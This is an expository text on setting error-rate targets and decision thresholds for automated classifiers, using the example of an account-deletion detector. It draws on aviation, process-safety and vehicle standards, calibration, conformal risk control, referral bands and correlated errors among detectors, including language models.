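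Aircraft certification has used numerical targets for decades. Manufacturers list the ways each system could fail, called failure conditions, and classify them by the severity of their effects. The FAA requires more severe failure conditions to be less probable.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
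| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The classification covers both kinds of error, so manufacturers have to consider what happens if a function fails to work and what happens if it works wrongly. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can bring an aircraft down. Such a system could raise false alerts, give misleading information or lose its ability to predict. Each failure can belong to a different class and so have a different limit.

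The figure of one in a billion comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s, and the FAA's account of it follows the steps of tolerable harm, exposure and sharing:

1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours.
2. The British authority roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, so systems as a whole should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
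3. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check this total turned out to be impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion.

*Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) gives a slightly different history, starting from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and presenting one per 10 million as a deliberate improvement on that record. In both versions, the 10% and the 100 are round numbers, so the result is more a workable convention than a measurement. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed under the full set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

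Dividing the total allowed failure rate among 100 failure conditions makes the limit for each one much stricter. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would experience any one condition at its limit about once in 330 years. If all 100 conditions were at their limits, the fleet would have a catastrophe about every three years.

Besides meeting the numerical target, a manufacturer must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so the calculation normally concerns combinations of failures. A manufacturer that calculates a probability below one in a billion still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA says that the values are not goals for the accident rate and apply only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. It does not consider it feasible to quantify the flight crew's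 errors.

Engineers can find design mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively, but a complex system has too many possible states for that. For complex systems, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a process of writing down requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process has to be more rigorous when a malfunction would do more harm.

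### Integrity levels in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries state their reliability targets as a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. For a tank's high-level trip, this is the miss rate of the whole trip. IEC 61511-1, the process industry's standard for automatic safety functions, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels.

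| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a plant's owners will tolerate one major spill from a tank in 20,000 years. The tank's ordinary controls fail to stop a filling operation once in 10 years, so the trip will be needed about 2,000 times in that period and may fail only once. Its probability of failure on demand can be at most 1 in 2,000, which is level 3. If an alarm lets an operator stop nine out of ten of these overfills before the trip has to act, the trip may fail once in 200 demands, and level 2 is enough. It is difficult, however, to decide how much credit the operator deserves.

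The result depends heavily on how often the trip has to act. Operators may come to rely on it to end ordinary filling, as happened at the Buncefield depot. If they did so every week, a trip that failed once in 200 demands would let the tank overflow about every four years. The trip would be no less reliable, but the owners' estimate of exposure would be wrong by a factor of thousands. The standard has a separate scale, in dangerous failures per hour, for functions that a plant relies on continuously.

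The target covers every component from the sensor to the valve. Many failures on demand come from faults that stay hidden until the function has to act, so reliability depends on how often the components are tested. In an example from the FAA's guidance, an aircraft part fails silently an average of 4 times per million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has failed by the time of the check is about 0.4%. That exceeds the FAA's limit of 0.1% for hidden faults that leave an aircraft one failure away from a catastrophe. Checking every 100 hours would reduce the chance to about 0.04%.

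Integrity levels do not limit false trips. A trip that shut the plant down every minute could reach level 4, because it would never fail on demand. The owners therefore need a second target for false trips, such as at most one in five years. Operators bypass trips that go off too often, so limiting false trips also helps to meet the integrity target.

### Rules that limit both errors

An automated external defibrillator is the portable kind that bystanders use on someone who has collapsed. It analyzes the heart rhythm, and its act verdict is "shock". The American Heart Association published performance goals for these devices in 1997, with separate figures for the two errors:

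- The device should recommend a shock for more than 90% of recordings of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that it mainly exists to treat, and for more than 75% of recordings of a rapid ventricular tachycardia, another dangerous rhythm.
- It should withhold the shock for more than 99% of recordings of a normal rhythm, and for more than 95% of recordings of other rhythms that a shock does not help, including a flat line.

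The goals are strictest for patients whose hearts are beating normally, who have the most to lose from a wrong shock. The platform could likewise set a stricter limit on wrong deletions for accounts that people depend on for income.

False-positive rates of 1% and 5% are at least 100,000 times what the platform can allow. They can be acceptable for a defibrillator because the base rate is high: bystanders attach one only to a person who seems to be in cardiac arrest. Suppose 300 of 1,000 such people have a rhythm a shock can treat. A device that shocks 90% of them and 5% of the others gives 270 correct shocks and 35 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. With the same error rates, the platform would delete 900 abusive accounts and about 500,000 innocent ones.

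The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, also addresses both false positives and missed cases, but much less evenly. The car brakes by itself when the classifier's verdict is "crash imminent". The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued the standard in 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 362 lives a year. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* explains NHTSA's reasoning.

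The standard is strict about misses. In track tests at speeds of up to 62 mph, a car must not touch the vehicle ahead, and in other tests it must not touch a pedestrian dummy in daylight or in the dark. Several manufacturers and suppliers asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it succeeded in five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused and required a car to pass every run, because it considered the technology mature and the test conditions ideal.

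Only two tests cover wrong braking. In one, the car drives at 50 mph towards a steel plate like those that cover trenches at roadworks. In the other, it passes between two cars stopped in the neighboring lanes. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, in either test. Consumer Reports, an organization that tests products, asked for a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind and tire friction and is unlikely to cause a crash.

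NHTSA calls these two tests a baseline and says they are far from comprehensive. A supplier group objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass them. The tests also don't measure the rate of false braking per mile, which is what matters at this scale. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so if every vehicle had the system, one false hard stop per million miles would mean about 3 million a year. NHTSA considered requiring cars to record every significant automatic braking event, which could have helped investigators estimate that rate, but decided against it. Volkswagen pointed out that judging whether the braking was justified would usually require camera footage, which most current cars cannot store. For false braking that the tests don't cover, NHTSA relies on manufacturers' own incentives and on its power to treat excessive false braking as a safety defect.

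Manufacturers argued that banning any contact would cause false braking, because a car would have to decide earlier, with less evidence. NHTSA answered that better sensors and software can reduce both false braking and missed cases. Both arguments are right in principle, so the dispute is about whether the technology will be good enough in time. At least one of the six model year 2023 cars that NHTSA tested met all the pedestrian requirements. This shows that avoiding contact is possible, but not that a whole fleet can do it without false braking.

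On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a new rule, although the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the change is final. The agency said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected, and that in preliminary tests model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking, for which the standard sets no rate.

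The carmakers' association sued in January 2025 to block the standard. The court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the association still says the standard will make cars brake unpredictably unless it is substantially changed.

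### Common mistakes

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless as a target when the base rate is low. The platform's new detector has an accuracy of 99.90%, but a detector that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it is wrong only about the 1,000 abusive accounts.

A per-decision target also goes out of date when the number of decisions changes. If the platform meets its target of 1 in 10 million and then starts checking every account daily instead of monthly, it will delete about 30 innocent accounts a month instead of one, assuming each check carries the same independent risk. Showing that a detector meets the target takes tens of millions of cases. A trial on 10,000 innocent accounts would produce no wrong deletions 90% of the time even if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the target.

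Designers sometimes count the same human check twice. Suppose a vendor's software wrongly flags 1% of legitimate posts, but the vendor advertises a false-positive rate of 0.1% because it measured the rate after its own reviewers had removed nine-tenths of the false positives. A platform with 10 million legitimate posts a month plans to have its moderators do the same review. Their review will only bring the rate down from 1% to the advertised 0.1%, leaving about 10,000 wrong deletions a month. If the platform's managers assume the review will cut the advertised rate tenfold, they will expect about 1,000. A plant can make a similar mistake by counting one operator as two separate safeguards, one for answering the alarm and one for pressing the emergency stop, since both fail if the operator is away from the desk.

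It is also a mistake to apply a reliability target meant for random hardware faults to a classifier. A second valve of the same type can greatly reduce the chance that both fail at once, because valves wear out at different times, but a second copy of a classifier adds no protection because it gives the same wrong verdict on the same account. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that rule, two copies of one model count as one safeguard, and so might two different models trained on the same mislabelled examples.

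Engineers can estimate a learned classifier's error rate, but the rate depends on the cases it receives as well as on the software. A detector trained on last year's accounts may do much worse when the platform opens in a new country, even though the detector itself hasn't changed. The reliability target should therefore specify which accounts it covers, for example "at most 1 wrong deletion per 10 million checks of innocent accounts in the countries where the platform now operates". The managers would then have to measure the rate again before using the detector anywhere else.

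## Choosing the threshold and adding an undecided verdict

Once the managers have set a target, engineers have to choose the score at which the platform deletes an account. If they know how harmful each kind of error is and can read the score as a probability, they can calculate the threshold. If they know only the highest false-positive rate the managers will accept, they can find the threshold from a sample of innocent accounts. With either method, they can also leave doubtful accounts undecided.

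### The break-even probability

Suppose an account is abusive with probability p, a wrong deletion costs W and a miss costs M. Deleting the account costs (1 − p)W on average, because the deletion is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving it up costs pM on average. Deletion is at least as good a choice when (1 − p)W ≤ pM, which rearranges to:

p ≥ W/(W + M)

If a wrong deletion is 99 times as bad as a miss, the platform should delete an account only when it is at least 99% likely to be abusive. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For the fuel tank, where a missed overflow was 10,000 times as bad as a false trip, the trip should activate as soon as the probability of an overflow reaches about 0.01%.

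The threshold depends only on how many times as bad a wrong deletion is as a miss. If it is between 50 and 200 times as bad, the threshold lies between 98.0% and 99.5%. The rule minimizes average harm but doesn't limit the number of wrong deletions. If the platform deleted 500 accounts a month that were each 99% likely to be abusive, about five deletions would be wrong, and the managers accept only one.

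The weights given to false positives and misses can also help in choosing between classifiers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as content moderators, with "flag" as the act verdict. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items, far more than the other general-purpose models, but flagged only 10% of harmless ones. It had the lowest weighted error when at most 5% of the content was harmful, because nearly all items were then harmless and could only produce false positives. Counting a miss as ten times as bad as a false positive favored models that missed less.

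### Whether the score is a probability

The break-even rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the classifier is right. Among 1,000 accounts with scores near 0.99, about 990 should be abusive. Engineers can check this by grouping labelled cases by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that is abusive. If only 850 of the 1,000 are abusive, the classifier is overconfident in that range, and a threshold of 0.99 produces 15 times as many false positives there as the engineers intended.

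All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. In the worst case, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points. Hu corrected the scores by temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by one number fitted to labelled cases. The fitted numbers ranged from 2.7, which turns a stated 99% into 85%, to 9.0, which turns it into 62%. The correction reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The models were small and most were a year or more old, so the gaps may differ in newer ones, but the check takes little enough effort to run on any model.

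A small average gap can also hide large errors near the threshold. Nearly all of the platform's accounts have scores close to zero, so the average gap would be small even if every score above 0.9 were badly wrong. Engineers therefore need to check the scores near the threshold separately.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrate a score on a test set that is half abusive accounts and half innocent ones. A score of 0.99 is then 99 times as common among abusive accounts as among innocent ones. On the platform, where only one account in 10,000 is abusive, an account with the same score has odds of abuse of 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%.

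A calibrated score can still be useless. If a classifier gave every account a score of 0.0001, the platform's base rate, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate abusive accounts from innocent ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a milder version of this problem when they tested ways to decide which of a language model's answers a system should act on. The act verdict was "correct". They compared two scores:

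- **The model's own stated confidence** had an average calibration gap of only 7 points. But it took just eight different values across 10,705 answers and ranked them hardly better than chance. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would have acted on almost every answer, and 18% of those answers were wrong.
- **A small classifier that read the model's internal state** had a gap of 22 points but ranked the answers much better. At the same threshold, it accepted 76% of the correct answers, and only 5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

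Rescaling can fix poor calibration but not a poor ranking. The experiment used one small model and mostly one set of reading-comprehension questions, so the order of methods may differ for other models.

### Capping the false-positive rate

People often find it easier to agree on a limit for false positives than on how much harm is done when a stranger loses their photographs. In Neyman–Pearson classification, engineers set the highest false-positive rate they can allow and then minimize misses. For a given score, they use the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within that limit. They need a score that tends to be higher for abusive accounts, but they don't need calibrated probabilities or an estimate of how harmful each kind of error is.

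According to *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018), the designers of Gmail's spam filter limited the share of good emails sent to the spam folder to 0.05% and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach the inbox, because users mind losing an important email more than deleting some spam.

The obvious way to apply a cap is to take some innocent accounts and set the threshold so that exactly the allowed share of them scores above it. This breaks the cap about half the time, because a sample is as likely to be lucky as unlucky. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, confirmed this with 1,000 simulated data sets and a cap of 5%. They proposed a procedure that leaves a margin:

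1. Train the classifier, but keep n innocent accounts out of the training data.
2. Score these held-out accounts and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the chance that using the k-th lowest score as the threshold would break the cap.
4. Use the lowest rank for which that chance is at most 5%, and delete only accounts that score above it.

To calculate the chance in step 3, let α be the cap and q the score that exactly a share α of all innocent accounts would exceed. The k-th lowest held-out score is too low a threshold only if at least k of the n held-out accounts score below q. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance is the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j accounts from n.

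This also gives the smallest usable sample. The strictest threshold the procedure can choose is the highest held-out score, and it is too low only if all n accounts fall below the critical score. The chance of that is (1 − α)^n, which must be at most 0.05, so:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

For a cap of 0.1%, this is 2.9957/0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the engineers need at least 2,995 innocent accounts.

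| Cap on the false-positive rate | Innocent cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

A larger sample lets the engineers choose a threshold that brings the false-positive rate closer to the cap. With 2,995 accounts, the true rate averages about 0.03%, a third of what the managers allow, so the platform misses more abusive accounts than it has to. With 10,000 accounts, the engineers can let four of them score above the threshold, compared with ten under the obvious method.

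The last row of the table is a serious problem for the platform, which would need three months' worth of different accounts, each confirmed innocent by staff. If some were actually abusive, their high scores would push the threshold up and cause more misses. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) offers a correction for such mislabelled cases, but the platform would still be millions of accounts short. It will therefore need a looser cap on this classifier and other safeguards to back it up.

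Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on email filters in *ConformalGuard*, where the verdict that triggered action was "phishing". For each new email, they counted how many of 2,000 held-out legitimate emails had an equal or higher suspicion score. To keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%, the filter acted only if that count was 19 or lower. They compared this method with a threshold tuned in the ordinary way on separate labelled emails.

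| Model | False-positive rate, tuned | False-positive rate, held-out method | Miss rate, tuned | Miss rate, held-out method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 43.6% |

The held-out method kept all three models under the cap, but its threshold for GPT-4o missed almost half of the unwanted emails. Claude and GPT-4o each gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so their thresholds could move only in large steps. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o gave finer scores and reduced its miss rate to 27%. Bista and colleagues recommend rejecting a classifier if meeting the cap causes too many misses.

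Their guarantee is weaker than Tong and colleagues' because it holds on average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn, while Tong and colleagues' procedure gives 95% confidence in the threshold the engineers actually use. For a cap of 0.1%, the weaker guarantee requires only 999 innocent cases instead of 2,995.

### The undecided verdict

With a single threshold, the platform must treat an account at 98.9% quite differently from one at 99.1%. If it adds an undecided verdict, it could refer doubtful accounts to a person, run a slower check or observe them for longer. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) credits the classical theory of this "reject option" to Chow's 1970 work.

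Let R be the cost of referring an account, including the cost of any mistakes the recipient makes. Referral has the lowest expected cost when R is less than both (1 − p)W and pM, which means p lies between R/M and 1 − R/W. Suppose a miss costs 1 unit, a wrong deletion 99 and a referral 0.1. The platform should then clear accounts below 10%, delete those above 99.9% and refer the rest. With a single threshold at 99%, it would delete some of the accounts it now refers and clear many more of them. If a referral cost 0.99 units or more, the referral band would disappear and the single threshold would be best.

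The invented figures from the earlier threshold table show how the width of the band affects errors and workload.

| Policy | Innocent accounts deleted | Abusive accounts cleared | Accounts referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.90 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| One threshold at 0.99 | 5 | 500 | 0 |
| Refer from 0.90 to 0.99 | 5 | 200 | 495 |
| Refer from 0.50 to 0.99 | 5 | 50 | 10,445 |

With the narrow band, false positives and missed cases are each as low as under the better of the two single thresholds, and staff receive 495 referrals a month. A wider band reduces automatic errors further but adds referrals, and the returns diminish quickly. Of the 495 accounts referred under the narrow band, 300 are abusive. Widening the band adds 9,950 referrals, of which only 150, or about one in 66, are abusive accounts.

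Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in simulations with several score distributions. They assumed calibrated scores and reviewers who never make mistakes, so their results are an upper limit on what a band can achieve.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides automatically. It is 99.9% on the platform even with the wide band, because nearly all accounts are plainly innocent. Coverage among the accounts that a detector flags is therefore more informative.

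An undecided band removes errors only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. When Hu passed the less confident half of the items to reviewers, the error rate among the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but OLMo-2-7B still got 25% of the rest wrong. Temperature scaling could not help, because it doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026) train a second model to predict when a moderation model's output is unreliable, and use the costs of errors and reviews to decide which cases to escalate.

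Some targets require many referrals even if the ranking is perfect. Kotte shows that if a classifier is wrong in a share μ of cases, and at most a lower share α of its automatic decisions may be wrong, it must leave at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the cases undecided. It can reach this minimum only if every undecided case would have been an error. The detector from the previous section flags 900 abusive accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 92% of its flags are wrong. For at most 1% of deletions to be wrong, the platform must leave about 92% of the flagged accounts undecided. With a perfect ranking, it could delete at most 909 accounts, 9 of them innocent.

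### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a general method for choosing a threshold from labelled cases so that the average harm stays below a limit. On the platform, it would work as follows.

1. Define a loss for each case, such as 1 for a wrong deletion and 0 for anything else. The loss must never rise when the threshold becomes more cautious.
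2. Collect n labelled cases that played no part in training.
3. For each possible threshold, add up the losses it would have caused on those cases.
4. Add 1, the largest possible loss, as if the next case were certain to go wrong, and divide the total by n + 1.
5. Use the least cautious threshold for which the result is within the limit.

With 999 labelled cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may cause at most nine wrong deletions among them, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%. The average loss on the next case is then at most 1%, for any classifier and any distribution of its scores.

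The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the new case were shuffled in with the n labelled ones, it would be equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Its expected loss would then equal the average loss over all of them. The engineers don't know the new case's loss, so they assume it is as large as possible.

The guarantee applies to an average. In a test on images of growths in the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of a growth that the software missed. The average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, but results varied by about 1.1 percentage points between splits, so many splits exceeded the limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to limit the average loss in the worst cases, which suits systems where a few very bad outcomes matter most.

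Several recent projects use the method to decide when software may act alone. In *CORA* (2026), an act verdict lets an AI agent carry out an action on a phone without asking its user. In *CRC-Router* (2026), it means that a medical finding is accepted without going to a clinician. Both limit the share of *all* cases in which the system acts and is wrong. The share of automatic actions that are wrong can be higher, although *CORA* describes its 1% setting as if it limited that share. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 100 of them without asking, a limit of 1% of all cases allows 10 harmful actions, which is 10% of those it carried out.

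*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), which applies a conformal threshold to security alerts, states this restriction. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) provides separate methods for the two quantities, which differ greatly when the base rate is low. On the platform, limiting wrong deletions to 0.01% of all accounts would still allow 1,000 a month, as many as there are abusive accounts.

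Exchangeability often fails in practice. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from one source and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, twice the cap. Kotte applied thresholds set on one data set to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was already above the target. The automatic decisions exceeded the target in 14 of them. A version that adjusted the threshold as feedback arrived did no better.

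Even a sample from the right source goes out of date. Banks often learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when a customer disputes it. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no procedure can guarantee today's error rate from such delayed evidence without assuming a limit on how much the rate has changed. The managers therefore have to decide how old a sample they will trust.

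### A legal triage system that did worse on new data

*Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) shows what can happen when engineers tune two thresholds without leaving a margin. The system scores whether a contract clause meets a rule. It labels the clause "compliant" if the score is high and "noncompliant" if it is low, and sends anything in between to a person. Either automatic verdict would settle the clause without anyone reading it.

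Atri tried combinations of 20 lower and 20 upper thresholds on a tuning set and chose the pair that automatically decided the most clauses with an error rate of at most 2%. The table shows the error rates for two versions of the model, one of which was trained with a strong penalty for missing a positive clause.

| | Ordinary model | Model trained to avoid misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic decisions, tuning data** | 0.17% | 0% |
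| **Automatic decisions, test data** | 1.2% | About 3% |
| **One threshold and no review, test data** | 0.90% | 3.02% |

The ordinary model's error rate rose about sevenfold on the test data but stayed within the limit. The other model went from no errors to well over the limit. Such a rise is likely when engineers search many combinations and keep the one that looks best, because its result is usually partly due to chance. The test contracts may also have been harder. The error rate on tuning data is a poor predictor of the error rate on new cases, so engineers should test the final thresholds on cases that weren't used to choose them.

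The undecided verdict didn't help either. The ordinary model sent 1.4% of the test clauses to a person, but its automatic decisions had a higher error rate than if it had decided every clause with one threshold. Atri acknowledges that the bands did not reduce the overall error.

The 2% limit was also too easy to meet. Only about 0.6% of the clauses were positive, so a program that labeled every clause negative would have made fewer errors than either model. Separate limits for the two automatic verdicts would have exposed such a program.

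### Does an undecided verdict only move the problem?

An undecided verdict can make a classifier look more accurate by passing the hard cases to someone else, if the reported error rate covers only automatic decisions. If the recipient sees the same record as the classifier and has no better way to judge it, referral adds cost and delay, and the recipient makes the errors instead of the classifier.

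The workload can also be too large. If each referral takes five minutes, the platform's narrow band creates about 41 hours of work a month, but the wide one creates 870, enough for roughly six full-time staff. About 96% of the accounts those staff see will be innocent, which may affect how carefully they look.

Deng's study of fraud detection suggests this concern is realistic. Deng simulated a system that could approve a payment, block it or send it to an analyst, and that could act automatically only when recent random checks showed a low enough error rate. Across three main data sets, the system handled between 67% and 84% of cases automatically. But the evidence was strong enough for automatic blocking in only one of them, so every automatic decision in the other two was an approval.

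Analysts still had to examine between 24% and 46% of all cases, because they also checked a sample of the automatic decisions. In one data set, raising the share of random checks from 5% to 10% reduced their total work, because better evidence allowed more automation. Raising it to 30% increased their work well beyond the original level. If the analysts could handle 30% of cases, their workload would have exceeded that capacity in 9%, 56% or 99% of the simulated periods, depending on the data set.

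The objection fails when referral, like waiting, brings new evidence. For example, a moderator can ask an account's owner for an explanation. HMRC's month of notice before it suspends child benefit is in effect an undecided verdict, and it works because the family can tell HMRC where it lives, which the travel records don't show.

The managers still have to decide what happens to cases that nobody resolves in time. If the accounts stay up, an overloaded queue leads to missed abuse. Deleting them after a deadline leads to wrong deletions instead, and gives an unresolved "undecided" verdict the same result as an "abusive" one, only later. HMRC's original treatment of claimants who did not reply had this flaw.

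## Combining detectors and taking reversible steps first

The platform cannot collect the 30 million confirmed innocent accounts it would need to show that a single classifier meets its target. Its managers can still protect innocent owners by requiring several detectors to agree before the system deletes an account, and by making the first automatic step one that staff can undo.

### Voting rules

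Suppose each detector has a false-positive rate f and a miss rate m, and the detectors make their mistakes independently.

- **Either of two detectors is enough.** An innocent account survives only if both detectors clear it, which has probability (1 − f)². The combined false-positive rate is therefore 1 − (1 − f)², or about 2f. An abusive account escapes only if both detectors miss it, so the miss rate is m².
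- **Both must agree.** The system deletes an innocent account only if both detectors are wrong about it, so the false-positive rate is f². An abusive account escapes if either detector misses it, which gives a miss rate of 1 − (1 − m)², or about 2m.
- **Two of three must agree.** Exactly two detectors wrongly flag an innocent account with probability 3f²(1 − f), and all three do so with probability f³. The false-positive rate is the sum, 3f² − 2f³. By the same reasoning, the miss rate is 3m² − 2m³.

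If k of n detectors must agree before an account is deleted, a wrong deletion requires at least k false positives and a missed account requires at least n − k + 1 misses. The table applies these rules to detectors like the one the platform bought earlier, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%.

| Rule | Wrong deletions a month | Abusive accounts caught |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9,999 | 900 |
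| Either of two | 19,988 | 990 |
| Both of two | 10 | 810 |
| Two of three | 30 | 972 |
| All three | 0.01 | 729 |

The two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than one detector does, which no change of threshold could achieve.

In theory, requiring all three to agree meets both of the platform's targets. It would cause one wrong deletion in about eight years and catch 73% of abusive accounts, above the 70% the managers need.

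### Common-cause failure

These figures depend on independence, which real detectors rarely have. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Suppose 5% of each detector's false positives come from a cause that misleads the other detectors too. Engineers call this share β (beta), and the false-positive rate when both of two detectors must agree becomes:

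[(1 − β)f]² + βf

The first term gives about 9 wrong deletions a month and the second gives 500, so the total rises from 10 to about 509. Requiring a third detector to agree hardly helps, because it reduces wrong deletions only from 509 to 500 and misses another 81 abusive accounts. To meet the target with three detectors, the platform would need a β of about 1 in 10,000 or less.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace this beta-factor model to K. N. Fleming's work in 1975 and describe it as perhaps the most widely used one. They note that the shared term is the same whether a plant needs one of two sensors to respond or two of three. Because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every sensor, it can be too pessimistic when a fault affects only some of them.

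The same pattern appears in false trips at process plants. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives formulas that also account for repair time, since two false signals trip a two-of-three system only if they overlap. Suppose each sensor on a fuel tank gives a false signal once in 10 years and technicians take 72 hours to repair it. If either of two sensors can trip the pump, it will trip falsely about every 5 years. When two of three sensors must agree, Ye's formula gives one false trip in about 2,000 years if the sensors fail independently, but one in about 180 years if β is 5%. The process industry's standard requires designers to state the highest false-trip rate they will allow, but Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore this requirement.

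To prevent shared failures, engineers look for the root cause, such as an update that misreads a country's time zone, and the coupling factor, which is the feature that exposes several safeguards to that cause. If two of the platform's detectors use log-in times, the faulty update will give both of them wrong times. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because one cause is likely to disable them together. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) extend this analysis to redundant software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* and stress the need to identify what couples the copies.

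Estimating β is difficult. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, includes a checklist of 37 questions for estimating it, about matters such as separation, training and the use of different designs. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the controller that makes the decision, and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous and the scores seem rather arbitrary.

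### Why models make the same mistakes

Two learned classifiers can have far more in common than two sensors do. If the platform's moderators once mislabelled many shopkeepers as spammers, any model trained on those labels will tend to repeat the mistake, whoever builds it.

Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after accounting for company and architecture.

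Models from different companies don't provide much more independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same cases.)

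This correlation can be converted into wrong deletions. If two detectors have the same false-positive rate f and their errors have correlation ρ (rho), they are both wrong about an innocent account with probability:

f² + ρf(1 − f)

When errors are rare, this is close to ρf, so ρ plays almost the same role as β. With f at 0.1% and ρ at 0.56, the platform would make about 5,600 wrong deletions a month even if it required both detectors to agree. A correlation measured at an error rate of 8% may not hold at 0.1%, so the platform would have to measure the correlation between its own detectors. But the result suggests that 5% is an optimistic guess for two similar models.

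Adding more models has little effect if their errors are strongly correlated. The average error of n models varies as much as that of n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent models, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

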